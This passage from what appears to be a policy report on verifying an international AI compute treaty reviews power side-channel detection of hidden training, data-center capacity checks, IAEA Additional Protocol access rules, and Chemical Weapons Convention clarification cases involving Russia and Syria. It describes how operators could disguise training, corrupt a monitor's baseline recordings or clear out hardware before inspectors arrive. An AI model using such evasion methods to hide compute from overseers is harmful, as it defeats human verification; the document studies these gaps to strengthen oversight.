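Re-running a declared job does not show whether the chips were also doing something else. Inspectors could investigate this by measuring a chip from outside, for example by recording its power draw. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model produces an output, a backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters, and an update that changes them. Inference has only the forward pass. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip draws less power during it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this drop in power makes training particularly easy to recognize.

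Researchers clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier, a program that learns categories from labeled examples, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not among its examples. Readings from the chip's own software can also work well, but the operator controls that software and could falsify them.

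Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned only from the other three. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, and the fourth between 48 and 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. An additional test raised this to at least 98 percent, but they designed it after seeing which disguise worked, and real inspectors might not be able to do that. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, which are harder to hide.

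A classifier of this kind depends on the quality of its examples of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a program only on permitted work, so that it flags anything else. This suits a purpose declaration well, because an alarm means that the chip's activity does not match what the operator declared. The state would have to explain that anomaly, and inspectors would not first have to identify the activity as training.

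Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours while it was idle, running inference or training. A program learned from recordings of the declared work, which was inference and idle time, and then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

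That false alarm rate would be a problem in a real data center, since one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours means about 2,700 false alarms a day at a site with 1,000 chips. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single alarm. The verification body could choose to respond only when many connected chips raised alarms together, since a large training run would involve hundreds of them. But a software update could also affect hundreds of chips at once, and Kimpson's experiment used a single chip, so it could not test this.

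The method also depends on the recordings of permitted work that inspectors make at the start. When Kimpson left idle time out of these recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time on the test day, so inspectors would quickly notice that something was wrong. When he instead included idle time in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, but not in those used to teach the program what normal work looks like, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and never sounded an alarm. An operator who secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording could cause a similar failure. Inspectors can test the monitor by giving it work they know to be training, but this does not expose every kind of corruption, so they would need control over the chips while they recorded.

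Both experiments used one H200, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. The largest models are thousands of times bigger and run on many chips at once. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the detector. The results justify trials in working data centers, but a treaty could not yet rely on the error rates.

Measuring a whole building's power use would need far fewer sensors than measuring every chip's. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines this approach using simulated data, in which a facility that declares inference secretly replaces it with training. Training repeats the same step, which gives the building's power use a regular rhythm that the simulated inference lacks. However, the meter can miss this rhythm if anything between it and the chips filters out those frequencies.

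### Do the declared jobs fill the capacity?

The three jobs at the invented data center account for about 1.95 million of its 2.16 million chip-hours. If the operator secretly used the remaining 207,000 chip-hours for training at 40 percent of peak speed, they would yield about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is less than a third of the draft's main limit but three times its limit on post-training. The operator would need to show that the chips were idle during those hours, which requires the same exact compute balance that is hard to achieve at a larger site.

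The chatbot job deserves more attention because it takes up 1.73 million chip-hours. If the declaration were false and the chips were training instead, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues describe several signs of such a false declaration: the declared job would seem unnecessarily slow, the chips would use more power than it needed, or their detailed power pattern would not fit the job. Re-running a sample would help inspectors check for slowness by showing how many chips the chatbot requires. However, slowness can have innocent causes, such as inefficient software or a lack of users at night, and Baker and colleagues say that predicting how fast a job should run is an unsolved problem.

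An honest declaration can also differ from the actual FLOP. Developers often repeat calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who claims a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference is five times the size of a run that the MIRI draft would ban. The form should therefore have separate entries for the operations the method requires and those the chips performed.

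Another approach is to test whether a chip has room for a second job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks at how long test calculations and memory access take, since competing work changes these times. Inspectors would not have to trust the chip's own reports. In a forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the author would want at least one of three things to be confident that checking inference would slow training substantially: proof that declared work took up more than 95 percent of the computation or memory, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-running declared work in a way that left almost no room for hidden messages in the outputs. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

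### Reinforcement learning and vague categories

A correct measurement can still put reinforcement learning compute in the wrong class. In the earlier example, 83 percent of the FLOP went into generating trial answers. A power sensor would correctly classify this work as inference, and the developer could truthfully declare it as inference, even though all of it served to train a model.

The general purpose criterion sensibly treats having a model write answers in order to train on them as training. But a sensor cannot detect what somebody intends to do with the answers, so inspectors would have to follow the outputs and check whether they went to customers or into a training data set. This is difficult when the same answers go to both, as when a company uses conversations with its customers to improve its next model. An agreement could require the operator to declare any use of a model's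 outputs for training, even if it decides on that use months later.

The three classes are also too broad, so the form should ask for the purpose as well as the class. Weather forecasting, for example, could fall into any of the three, as a conventional simulation, the training of an AI model on past weather, or the use of a trained model. "Inference" could mean a chatbot for the public, safety tests, or AI systems doing research on how to build better AI, and the MIRI draft would restrict the last of these. Scher and colleagues think verifying that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. They accepted this gap partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI research much, a reason that becomes weaker as models improve.

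Some possible rules would require still more detail. Cankaya's examples in the forum version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* include keeping a model's reasoning readable to humans and not developing advanced models that reason in a form people cannot follow. An operator could declare a training run accurately, with the right FLOP and class, and still break either rule. Inspectors would need to examine the model itself to find out, which raises much greater confidentiality problems than a list of jobs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods says that sufficiently capable AI systems might eventually do some of this work without leaking sensitive data.

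More specific categories would reduce the problem. Operators could declare inference for outside customers separately from inference for internal use, and identify any job that produces training data or is used for AI research. They will still need a category for work that fits nowhere else. That category should be capped at a fixed number of chip-hours rather than a percentage of capacity, since even 1 percent of a very large site's capacity would be enough for a banned run.

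## The IAEA procedure: questions first, then access

When a state's chip accounts don't balance, or a declared chatbot occupies far more hardware than it needs, the verification body has to question the state, and it needs to know when it may send inspectors. The IAEA has a well-tested procedure for this in the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that its Board of Governors approved in May 1997 and that states accept in addition to their ordinary safeguards agreements. The state files a broad declaration, and the agency asks about anything that does not fit. After the state has had a chance to explain, inspectors may visit places beyond those open to routine inspection, which the Protocol calls complementary access.

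### Iraq and the building next door

Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material. Under INFCIRC/153, a state reports its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors on routine visits go to agreed points inside declared plants, where they can measure the material. Iraq had accepted these rules, and the agency was inspecting reactors at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, while Iraq pursued parts of its secret weapons program on the same site. Some of this work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings and little information that would have given them a reason to.

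After 1991 the agency's staff sorted the possible remedies into measures they could already take and measures that needed new legal authority. The drafters added a protocol to INFCIRC/153 instead of amending it. Laura Rockwood, who drafted most of the protocol, explains in PNNL's *Transcript of Interview with Laura Rockwood* (2006) that reopening INFCIRC/153 might have let governments take back rights the agency already had.

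### North Korea and the special inspection

INFCIRC/153 already gave the agency one way to get beyond the agreed points. It provides for a special inspection when the information a state has supplied, including its explanations, is not enough for the agency to do its job. The agency and the state must consult at once, but the agency gets access to additional places only if the state agrees. If the state refuses, the matter goes to the Board, as it did with North Korea in 1993.

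North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its first declaration, a month later, it reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1 percent of what a bomb might need, in a single experiment in 1990. It said the plutonium came from damaged fuel rods used in its small reactor at Yongbyon.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the plant for traces. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should match. These did not. The samples also showed when the separation had happened, because plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14.3 years, decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium and so resets the clock to zero. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241,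 the time since separation is roughly

t = 20.6 × ln(1 + R) years.

A ratio of 5 percent means about one year, 10 percent about two, and 16 percent about three. The inspectors concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

This showed that the declaration was wrong but not by how much. The undeclared plutonium could have weighed a few grams or several kilograms. The best remaining evidence was the waste, and American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that looked like waste storage. North Korea appeared to have disguised one with earth and trees. It said both were military sites with no connection to its nuclear program. Its explanations of the sample results did not satisfy the inspectors.

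Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two sites on February 9, 1993, and North Korea refused. Later that month he showed the satellite images to the Board in a closed session, and the Board gave North Korea about a month to provide access. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On April 1 the Board found under paragraph 19 that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It also found North Korea in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement.

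The Security Council asked North Korea in May to comply but did not impose sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor and did not let inspectors set aside the ones that could have shown how long the fuel had been inside. This destroyed much of the remaining evidence about the reactor's history. An agreement with the United States that October froze the reactor but postponed the full accounting until much of the work on two replacement reactors was done. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and inspectors never got into the two sites. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

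The IAEA took less than a year to get from a false declaration to a formal finding, which is fast compared with the time it took to resolve the plutonium gaps at Tokai. But the special inspection route turned a technical question about waste into a confrontation between governments, and the agency has hardly used it since. Rockwood says the drafters of the Protocol deliberately avoided the word "inspection" because they wanted a kind of access that would let the agency settle questions at a technical level, before they became political.

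### What the state declares

Article 2 of the Protocol asks for much more than a list of nuclear material. The main items, which the NPT Briefing Book reprints in full, differ in how firmly they bind the state and in when they fall due:

| Information | Strength of the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Government-backed fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material | Firm | 180 days, then every May 15 |
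| Every building on a nuclear site, its use, and a map | Firm | 180 days, then every May 15 |
| Workshops that make listed equipment, such as centrifuge parts | Firm | 180 days, then every May 15 |
| Plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years | Firm | 180 days, then every May 15 |
| Exports of listed equipment | Firm | Within 60 days of each quarter's end |
| Confirmation of an import that another state has reported | Firm, on request | 60 days |
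| Private research on enrichment, reprocessing or certain nuclear waste | Every reasonable effort | 180 days, then every May 15 |
| Activities at places that the agency thinks may be connected to a nuclear site | Every reasonable effort, on request | "In a timely fashion" |

The 180 days start when the Protocol enters into force. Each May update covers the previous calendar year. A state with nothing new to report must say so, which lets the agency distinguish it from a state that has failed to file.

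The softer duties mostly concern private companies and people outside the regulated nuclear industry. Many governments were unsure whether their laws and constitutions would let them force these parties to provide information or admit foreign inspectors. A state that asks a private laboratory for details and is refused has not necessarily broken the Protocol, but it would have to show that it had made a real effort to get them.

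Article 2.c then requires the state to expand on or clarify anything it has declared, if the agency asks and the request is relevant to safeguards. This duty has no deadline, unlike the duty to confirm an import.

### From question to visit

Article 4 gives the agency three grounds for complementary access, depending on the place:

- At nuclear sites, and at other places where the state has declared nuclear material, such as uranium mines, inspectors may choose locations selectively to make sure that nothing undeclared is there. They do not need a prior suspicion.
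- At a plant that the state says it has decommissioned, they may check that this is true.
- Anywhere else, including places that appear in no declaration, they need a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it.

The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose and want to see a different building there, two hours is enough, and in exceptional circumstances they may give less. The IAEA (2014), in a guide for governments that receive inspectors, gives the example of items about to leave the site as such a case. The notice must be in writing and state the reasons and the planned activities. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and its officials may come along as long as they do not slow the inspectors down.

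Having to apply for a visa before each visit would defeat the purpose of short notice, so the Protocol requires states to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. It also treats a new inspector as accepted unless the state objects within three months. Rockwood and her interviewer recall that under the old rules, a new inspector often waited years for a first inspection.

When there is a question or inconsistency, Article 4.d requires the agency to let the state clarify it, normally before the agency asks for access. If the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, inspectors may go first, but the agency still may not draw any conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. Rockwood described access before consultation as "a highly unusual situation". She thought environmental sampling and remote monitoring had made it very unlikely that a state could clean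 up in time.

Many questions have mundane answers. The IAEA's guide describes inspectors who compared a satellite image with a country's site declaration and found objects that the declaration did not mention. When they walked around the site, the discrepancies turned out to include a shed that had since been demolished and the shadow of a tree. In another case, a declaration described a building on a nuclear site only as "space debris observation". Inspectors gave two hours' notice, and the operator replied that the building belonged to the space ministry, whose staff worked in a distant city and visited twice a year. A government official flew in with the key but arrived after working hours. An inspector had meanwhile gone to the building to make sure that nothing changed, and the team sealed every way in for the night and entered the next day. Because of the seals, the delay did not leave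 the inspectors unsure of what had happened in the meantime.

### When the state cannot open the door

The Protocol also covers cases where a state cannot provide access. It allows no substitute on nuclear sites. At declared places without nuclear material, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts, a state that cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means without delay. If a state cannot open an undeclared place that the agency has picked, it may offer a neighboring location instead.

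At these undeclared places, inspectors must start with environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces or collecting soil, vegetation or water. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the question. This right is modest, but it is very hard to hide nuclear material from sampling. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles this way at three undeclared places in Iran, and for years it pursued the questions they raised.

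The provision for substitutes applies only to a state that is "unable" to give access. In practice, an unwilling state can look like an unable one, because a government can always cite a court order or a landowner's refusal. The agency cannot force its way in, so a serious dispute would end up before the Board. A state with secrets to protect has a better option in managed access, in which it and the agency arrange the visit so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing those secrets.

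Inspectors usually leave without giving a verdict, because laboratories need time to analyze what they collected. Article 10 requires the agency to tell the state within 60 days what it did and to send its overall conclusions once a year. If the visit concerned a question or inconsistency, the agency must also report the results within 30 days of establishing them. Because that period starts only when the results are ready, an honest state could wait much longer for the agency to clear it.

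### Why the checking may not be "mechanistic"

Article 4 opens with the rule that the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the information the state has declared. The wording came out of a dispute about ordinary inspections. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to reach a technical conclusion about every accounting area, usually once a year. Some governments thought inspectors did this by rote, without considering whether a particular check was useful, and did not want the same routine to spread to factories and private laboratories.

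The second volume of the negotiating history (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) follows the debate over access through 1996 and 1997. Japan, Brazil and several others wanted inspectors to have access only to resolve a question or inconsistency. Australia, Sweden and others objected that inspectors also needed to enter buildings at nuclear sites without such a reason, or they would again have to wait for one before looking next door, as in Iraq. The American delegation supported broad access at nuclear sites but warned that the agency would be "fighting the last war" if it could not also deal with undeclared sites. Under the compromise, inspectors could choose freely where to go at nuclear sites but needed a question or inconsistency to get access elsewhere. Governments found this easier to accept because they already regulated nuclear sites closely, while most of the other places were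 privately owned.

The negotiators never defined "mechanistically" or "systematically", and some did not understand the difference. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that the agency should not treat the expanded declaration like a material balance, in which inspectors check enough entries to reach a statistically sound conclusion. The committee also rejected random selection. The agency's staff choose where to go, and they decide whether a question exists, after consulting the state as far as practical. Brazil proposed that only a "significant" inconsistency should justify a visit. The committee rejected this because any state could have delayed inspectors by arguing about what was significant.

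This leaves the staff with considerable discretion. The main check on it is the Board, which controls their budget and can give orders to the Director General. The staff have since made their choices more uniform. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how teams identify the routes by which each state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They check short routes and those that involve sensitive material more often, and they use complementary access particularly to look for undeclared steps. Selective checking leaves many entries in a declaration unexamined in any given year, but a government that wants to cheat cannot easily predict which ones.

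### Protocols in force and visits made

By June 30, 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had the Protocol in force, according to the same IAEA report. The other 47 include Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, all of which have nuclear facilities. Adopting the Protocol is voluntary, and so far the agency has relied on persuasion.

The difference shows in the IAEA's conclusions for 2024, which JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, has tabulated. Of 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, the IAEA concluded for 75 that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 it concluded this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed, and for one it reached no conclusion. It did not draw the broader conclusion for any of the 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol.

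The agency made more than 3,000 inspections and other verification visits in 2024. In a typical recent year, only roughly 100 to 200 visits are for complementary access. Most questions end with a letter or a corrected declaration, so this low number probably means that asking questions before seeking access works as the procedure's drafters intended.

The five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers chose which parts of the Protocol to accept. The United States accepted nearly all of it but excluded information and places that bear directly on its national security. According to Rockwood, the Russian and Chinese protocols require information about dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states but do not provide for access.

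### What would carry over to data centers

The order of steps would suit an AI compute agreement well. For the unlisted building with the new substation, rules like the Protocol's would also require inspectors to give 24 hours' written notice of any visit and to report back to the state by a deadline. The state could answer questions before being accused of anything, and inspectors could visit without waiting for rival governments to vote.

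The ban on mechanistic checking would be harder to copy. It is tolerable in the nuclear system because inspectors still routinely count nuclear material under ordinary safeguards. An agreement that borrowed only the Protocol would have selective visits but no reliable count of chips. Drafters would do better to keep exact, routine counting at declared data centers and, for everything else, use selective access guided by questions.

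The largest difference is that a training run leaves nothing on a wall or in the soil that would reveal, years later, what the chips computed. Inspectors could still have answered their question from the waste at Yongbyon long after North Korea separated the plutonium, but an operator can erase logs and model files in minutes. Inspectors would learn nothing from swabbing surfaces and little more from visiting a neighboring location. They might measure heat or the power supply from outside the fence, but a cryptocurrency mine can also draw 20 megawatts. At an undeclared site they would therefore need the right to go inside at once, see the racks and read serial numbers. The Protocol comes closer to this in its rules for equipment makers, which let inspectors examine production and shipping records. Server assemblers and chip distributors would be the obvious counterparts.

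Hardware is harder to remove than files, but 24 hours may still be enough time to remove it. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so a site with 10,000 chips would have to move more than 160 tonnes of servers, and the trucks might show up on satellite images. Servers holding 1,000 chips, enough for a banned run in about a month, would weigh only about 16 tonnes, which one large truck could carry. The state would have to explain the empty racks, cooling pipes and power cables left behind, but the inspectors could no longer count the chips.

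Rockwood's "highly unusual" case, in which asking first would ruin the evidence, could therefore be quite common with compute. One remedy is to require an operator that receives a clarification request to keep all logs and saved models and leave the hardware where it is. Inspectors could also seal the building, as they did with the space ministry's. A guilty operator might still delete everything, but the deletion would itself be a breach.

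The deadlines would also have to be shorter. Under the Protocol's annual cycle, a state could finish a building in January 2027 and not report it until May 15, 2028. In those 500 days, a thousand H100s could complete about 17 runs of 10^24 FLOP. The Protocol also sets no time limit for clarifications, so a state could draw out the correspondence for months while a run finished. An AI agreement would need to require a first answer within days and allow more time for supporting documents.

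An AI agreement would also need a broader list of exports that states must report. The Protocol's list covers only items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. The agency's staff wanted to include dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses, but governments were not ready to go that far. AI chips have many ordinary uses, so a list restricted to goods with a single forbidden purpose would leave out nearly all of them.

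Two political conditions may be the hardest to reproduce. The first is that an international staff decides whether there is a question. In a bilateral treaty, the United States and China would question each other directly, and each might suspect the other of inventing inconsistencies to get a look at its best data centers. The second is that the Protocol's negotiators trusted the staff, within limits, not to abuse their freedom, so they could refuse Brazil's "significant" test. Two rivals would probably insist on a similar test and then disagree about what it meant.

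The nuclear powers could also choose their own terms in 1997 without defeating the Protocol's main purpose, which was to detect secret programs in other countries. In AI, the United States and China matter most. If the United States again excluded its national-security sites and China again refused access, inspectors could not check much of the compute the agreement was meant to limit.

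## Clarification requests under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, international staff decide what to ask, and the state has no fixed deadline for answering. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state ask another for clarification and allows ten days for a reply. Russia has received the best-known requests, and it has replied quickly without satisfying the governments that asked. In Syria, a permanent team of experts questioned the government about a single declaration for more than ten years. The team got much further than the governments that questioned Russia, but inspectors did not find a large cache of undeclared bombs until after the Syrian government had fallen.

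### From ten days to sixty

A state that doubts another's compliance can ask it directly for clarification. The other state must reply as soon as possible, and in any case within ten days. The reply must contain information "sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised" and explain how that information settles the matter.

States should try this first where possible, but they may go straight to the Executive Council, the body of 41 member states that oversees the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Council informs all the members of the request, and the procedure then runs as follows:

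| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Council forwards the request through the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff | 24 hours |
| The questioned state replies to the Council | 10 days |
| The Council passes the reply to the asking state | 24 hours |
| If the asking state finds the reply inadequate, it can have the Council ask again, and the Council may call for a group of experts | None |
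| If it is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council | None |
| If its doubt remains, it can request a special session of the Conference, where all members sit | After 60 days, or earlier if urgent |

The first round takes at most 12 days. The second has no time limit, so the questioned state can take the rest of the 60 days to prepare a further clarification.

The later steps also depend on votes. The Council would normally need two-thirds of its members, or 28, to call for the group of experts. The experts examine the available information and report the facts, but Article IX gives them no right to enter a building. A special session of the Conference needs the support of a third of the OPCW's 193 members, or 65.

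The asking state alone decides whether a reply is adequate, and judging it inadequate only allows that state to take the next step. Nobody else has to rule on the reply until the Council or the Conference takes up the whole dispute. The article also lets a state ask the Council to clear up doubts about its own conduct. A government facing false rumors of a hidden data center might welcome the same option under an AI agreement.

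### Challenge inspections

Any member can demand a challenge inspection without prior correspondence. OPCW inspectors can then visit any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the other state has no right to refuse. The Director-General must notify that state at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. The Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and neither of the two states may take part in that vote. A state asking for a group of experts, by contrast, needs 28 votes in favour.

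Access can take much longer than 12 hours. Under the Convention's Verification Annex, the state has up to 108 hours after the team lands to let it into the site, while the two sides negotiate what inspectors may see. Within 12 hours of the landing, the state must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site. It would therefore know which site the inspectors wanted for about a day before it had to record any traffic, and for up to five days before they entered. By then, a small data center could have been emptied, whereas a chemical plant would still have contaminated pipes.

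No state had ever requested a challenge inspection by February 2026, when five European governments accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, told Meduza that an inspection would probably achieve little because he thought an ordinary laboratory had made the poison and could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. The German chemical disarmament specialists Meier and Kelle (2021) had also reported doubts that an inspection could expose Russia's nerve agent program, and warned that Russia might request an inspection in return.

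A state that requests an inspection also risks appearing to clear the accused state if inspectors find nothing, and if the Council decided that the request was an abuse of the procedure, it could consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost. No state has ever requested an inspection, which probably adds to the problem, because the first request would be an extraordinary accusation. The IAEA's special inspection became hard to use after North Korea for much the same reason. An AI agreement could avoid this by allowing each party a set number of visits a year without having to justify them.

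### The questions about Navalny, 2021

Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia in August 2020. *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021) reports that German experts identified a Novichok nerve agent after he was transferred to Berlin, and that the OPCW's laboratory and two others, in France and Sweden, confirmed the finding. That October, Russia asked the OPCW about a visit by OPCW experts, but the two sides could not agree on the terms.

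On October 5, 2021, the United Kingdom and 44 other states put four questions to Russia under the direct procedure. They asked what Russia had done about the poisoning, what its investigations had concluded, what it would do next, and how its planned cooperation with the OPCW was progressing. Meier and Kelle describe such a request as the softest instrument in the Convention, and Russia had proposed using it in 2018 after the Salisbury poisoning. The 45 states also worded their request mildly, treating the attack as a possible failure by Russia to enforce the chemical weapons ban within its borders. This gave Russia a way to cooperate without admitting to a weapons program.

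Russia replied two days later with 235 pages containing its correspondence with the OPCW and European authorities, news articles, and parliamentary questions from the German far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. It also sent its own questions to Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Russia's ambassador called the reply a "worthy and legally calibrated response". Germany found that it answered none of the four questions, and according to the United Kingdom (2021), Russia had "made no attempt" to answer them.

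The four governments sent their own replies on October 18, and Russia made the same complaint about them. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021) acknowledged that the replies had arrived on time but called them "bereft of substance". Much of the document alleges a Western conspiracy, but at least one of Russia's questions, which asked for the formula of the poison, was reasonable. By Russia's account, Germany referred it to an OPCW report that omitted the formula at Germany's own insistence. Sweden referred it to Germany, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021). Governments have good reason not to publish the formula of a nerve agent, but the accusers had also withheld something the other side asked for.

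All the states involved met the deadline, but none accepted the others' answers. In November, 55 states backed a statement about the poisoning, ten fewer than are needed to call a special session of the Conference. More than four years later, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tougher measures against Russia, complained that member states had still not started a formal investigation.

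### The request of March 2026

Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart frogs, had killed him. Russia denied this and argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The toxin is not on the Convention's schedules, but the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical used to kill.

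On March 5, 2026, the five states sent a request through the Council. According to Germany (2026), the poisoning showed that Russia had a second undeclared weapons program besides Novichok. The Council's chair circulated Russia's reply on March 13 (OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026)), so Russia met the ten-day deadline. On May 4, 60 days after the request, France submitted another note about the request and the reply, and the chair sent it to the members (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026)).

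In July the Russian ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected the claim that Russia was unwilling to cooperate and said it had provided all clarifications on time, according to RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026). He seems to have been right about the deadline, but meeting a deadline proves little. In late November his deputy still said that the accusers had no convincing evidence, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия* (2026).

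### Ukraine

Ukraine has relied more on laboratory analysis than on clarification requests to Russia. By Ukraine's count, Russia used munitions containing hazardous chemicals more than 10,950 times between February 2023 and September 2025. Ukraine could not specify the type of most of these munitions, but the known ones include grenades with riot control agents, which the Convention bans as a method of warfare. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. In 2024 the OPCW called the early accusations from both sides "insufficiently substantiated", according to Hit 96.7's *Ukraine urges investigation into alleged Russian chemical weapons use*.

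Ukraine then gave samples to the OPCW for testing. Two OPCW reports, in November 2024 and February 2025, confirmed that the samples contained the tear gas CS, according to a Ukrainian letter circulated by the United Nations (2025). After these reports, Ukraine asked the Director-General to take steps towards an independent investigation.

This approach works when the accuser holds the evidence. Ukraine could hand over grenades and soil because they were on its own side of the front. A state that suspects a rival of hiding a data center has no such samples to send to a laboratory, because the chips are on the rival's territory.

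In July 2025, Russia also asked the OPCW to send a team of experts to confirm its accusations against Ukraine, according to *Ukraine Using and Mass Producing Chemical Weapons*, a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2025). By November 2026, Russia was hoping for a visit in 2027, Fenin (2026) reported in *Следствие везли*.

### Syria and the Declaration Assessment Team

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 facilities and of the chemicals shipped abroad in 2014.

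The OPCW's staff set up the Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. The team took samples, studied records and interviewed Syrian officials. It listed the contradictions it found as separate issues and kept each one open until it had enough evidence to close it. For example, Syria had declared that one of its production facilities had never been used, but the staff concluded that Syria had made nerve agent there or filled weapons with it.

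By October 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times and admitted to parts of the program it had left out, according to the Syrian human rights group SNHR. But only seven of the 26 issues raised since 2014 had been closed by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared. The report repeats the OPCW staff's long-standing judgment that they cannot consider the declaration accurate and complete.

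The team still needed the government's permission to enter Syria. From 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the consultations stalled.

Setting a deadline and penalizing Syria for missing it did not work either. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin at the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and all its remaining weapons, and to resolve every open issue. Syria did none of this. The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 and barred it from holding office in the OPCW, as Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader* (2025) describes, but the government still did not comply.

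### After December 2024

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government began to cooperate. The OPCW's information suggested that more than 100 additional locations might have been involved in the weapons program, compared with the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of them. At several undeclared sites, they found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets that Syria had never reported, along with thousands of pages of documents.

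In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites and munitions to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The team had been right to keep the file open, but it had not located these bombs in ten years of questions.

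Syria regained its rights on July 9, 2026, six years after the Council set the 90-day deadline. The 2021 decision had required Syria to resolve every issue first, which it had not done, but in November 2025 the Conference relaxed that condition by letting the Council take account of progress.

Syria's declaration remains incomplete despite its cooperation. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In early November, inspectors identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Assad's officials also hid or destroyed records. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he does not believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Iraq had the same trouble completing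 its declaration after 1991.

### Better questions for a data center

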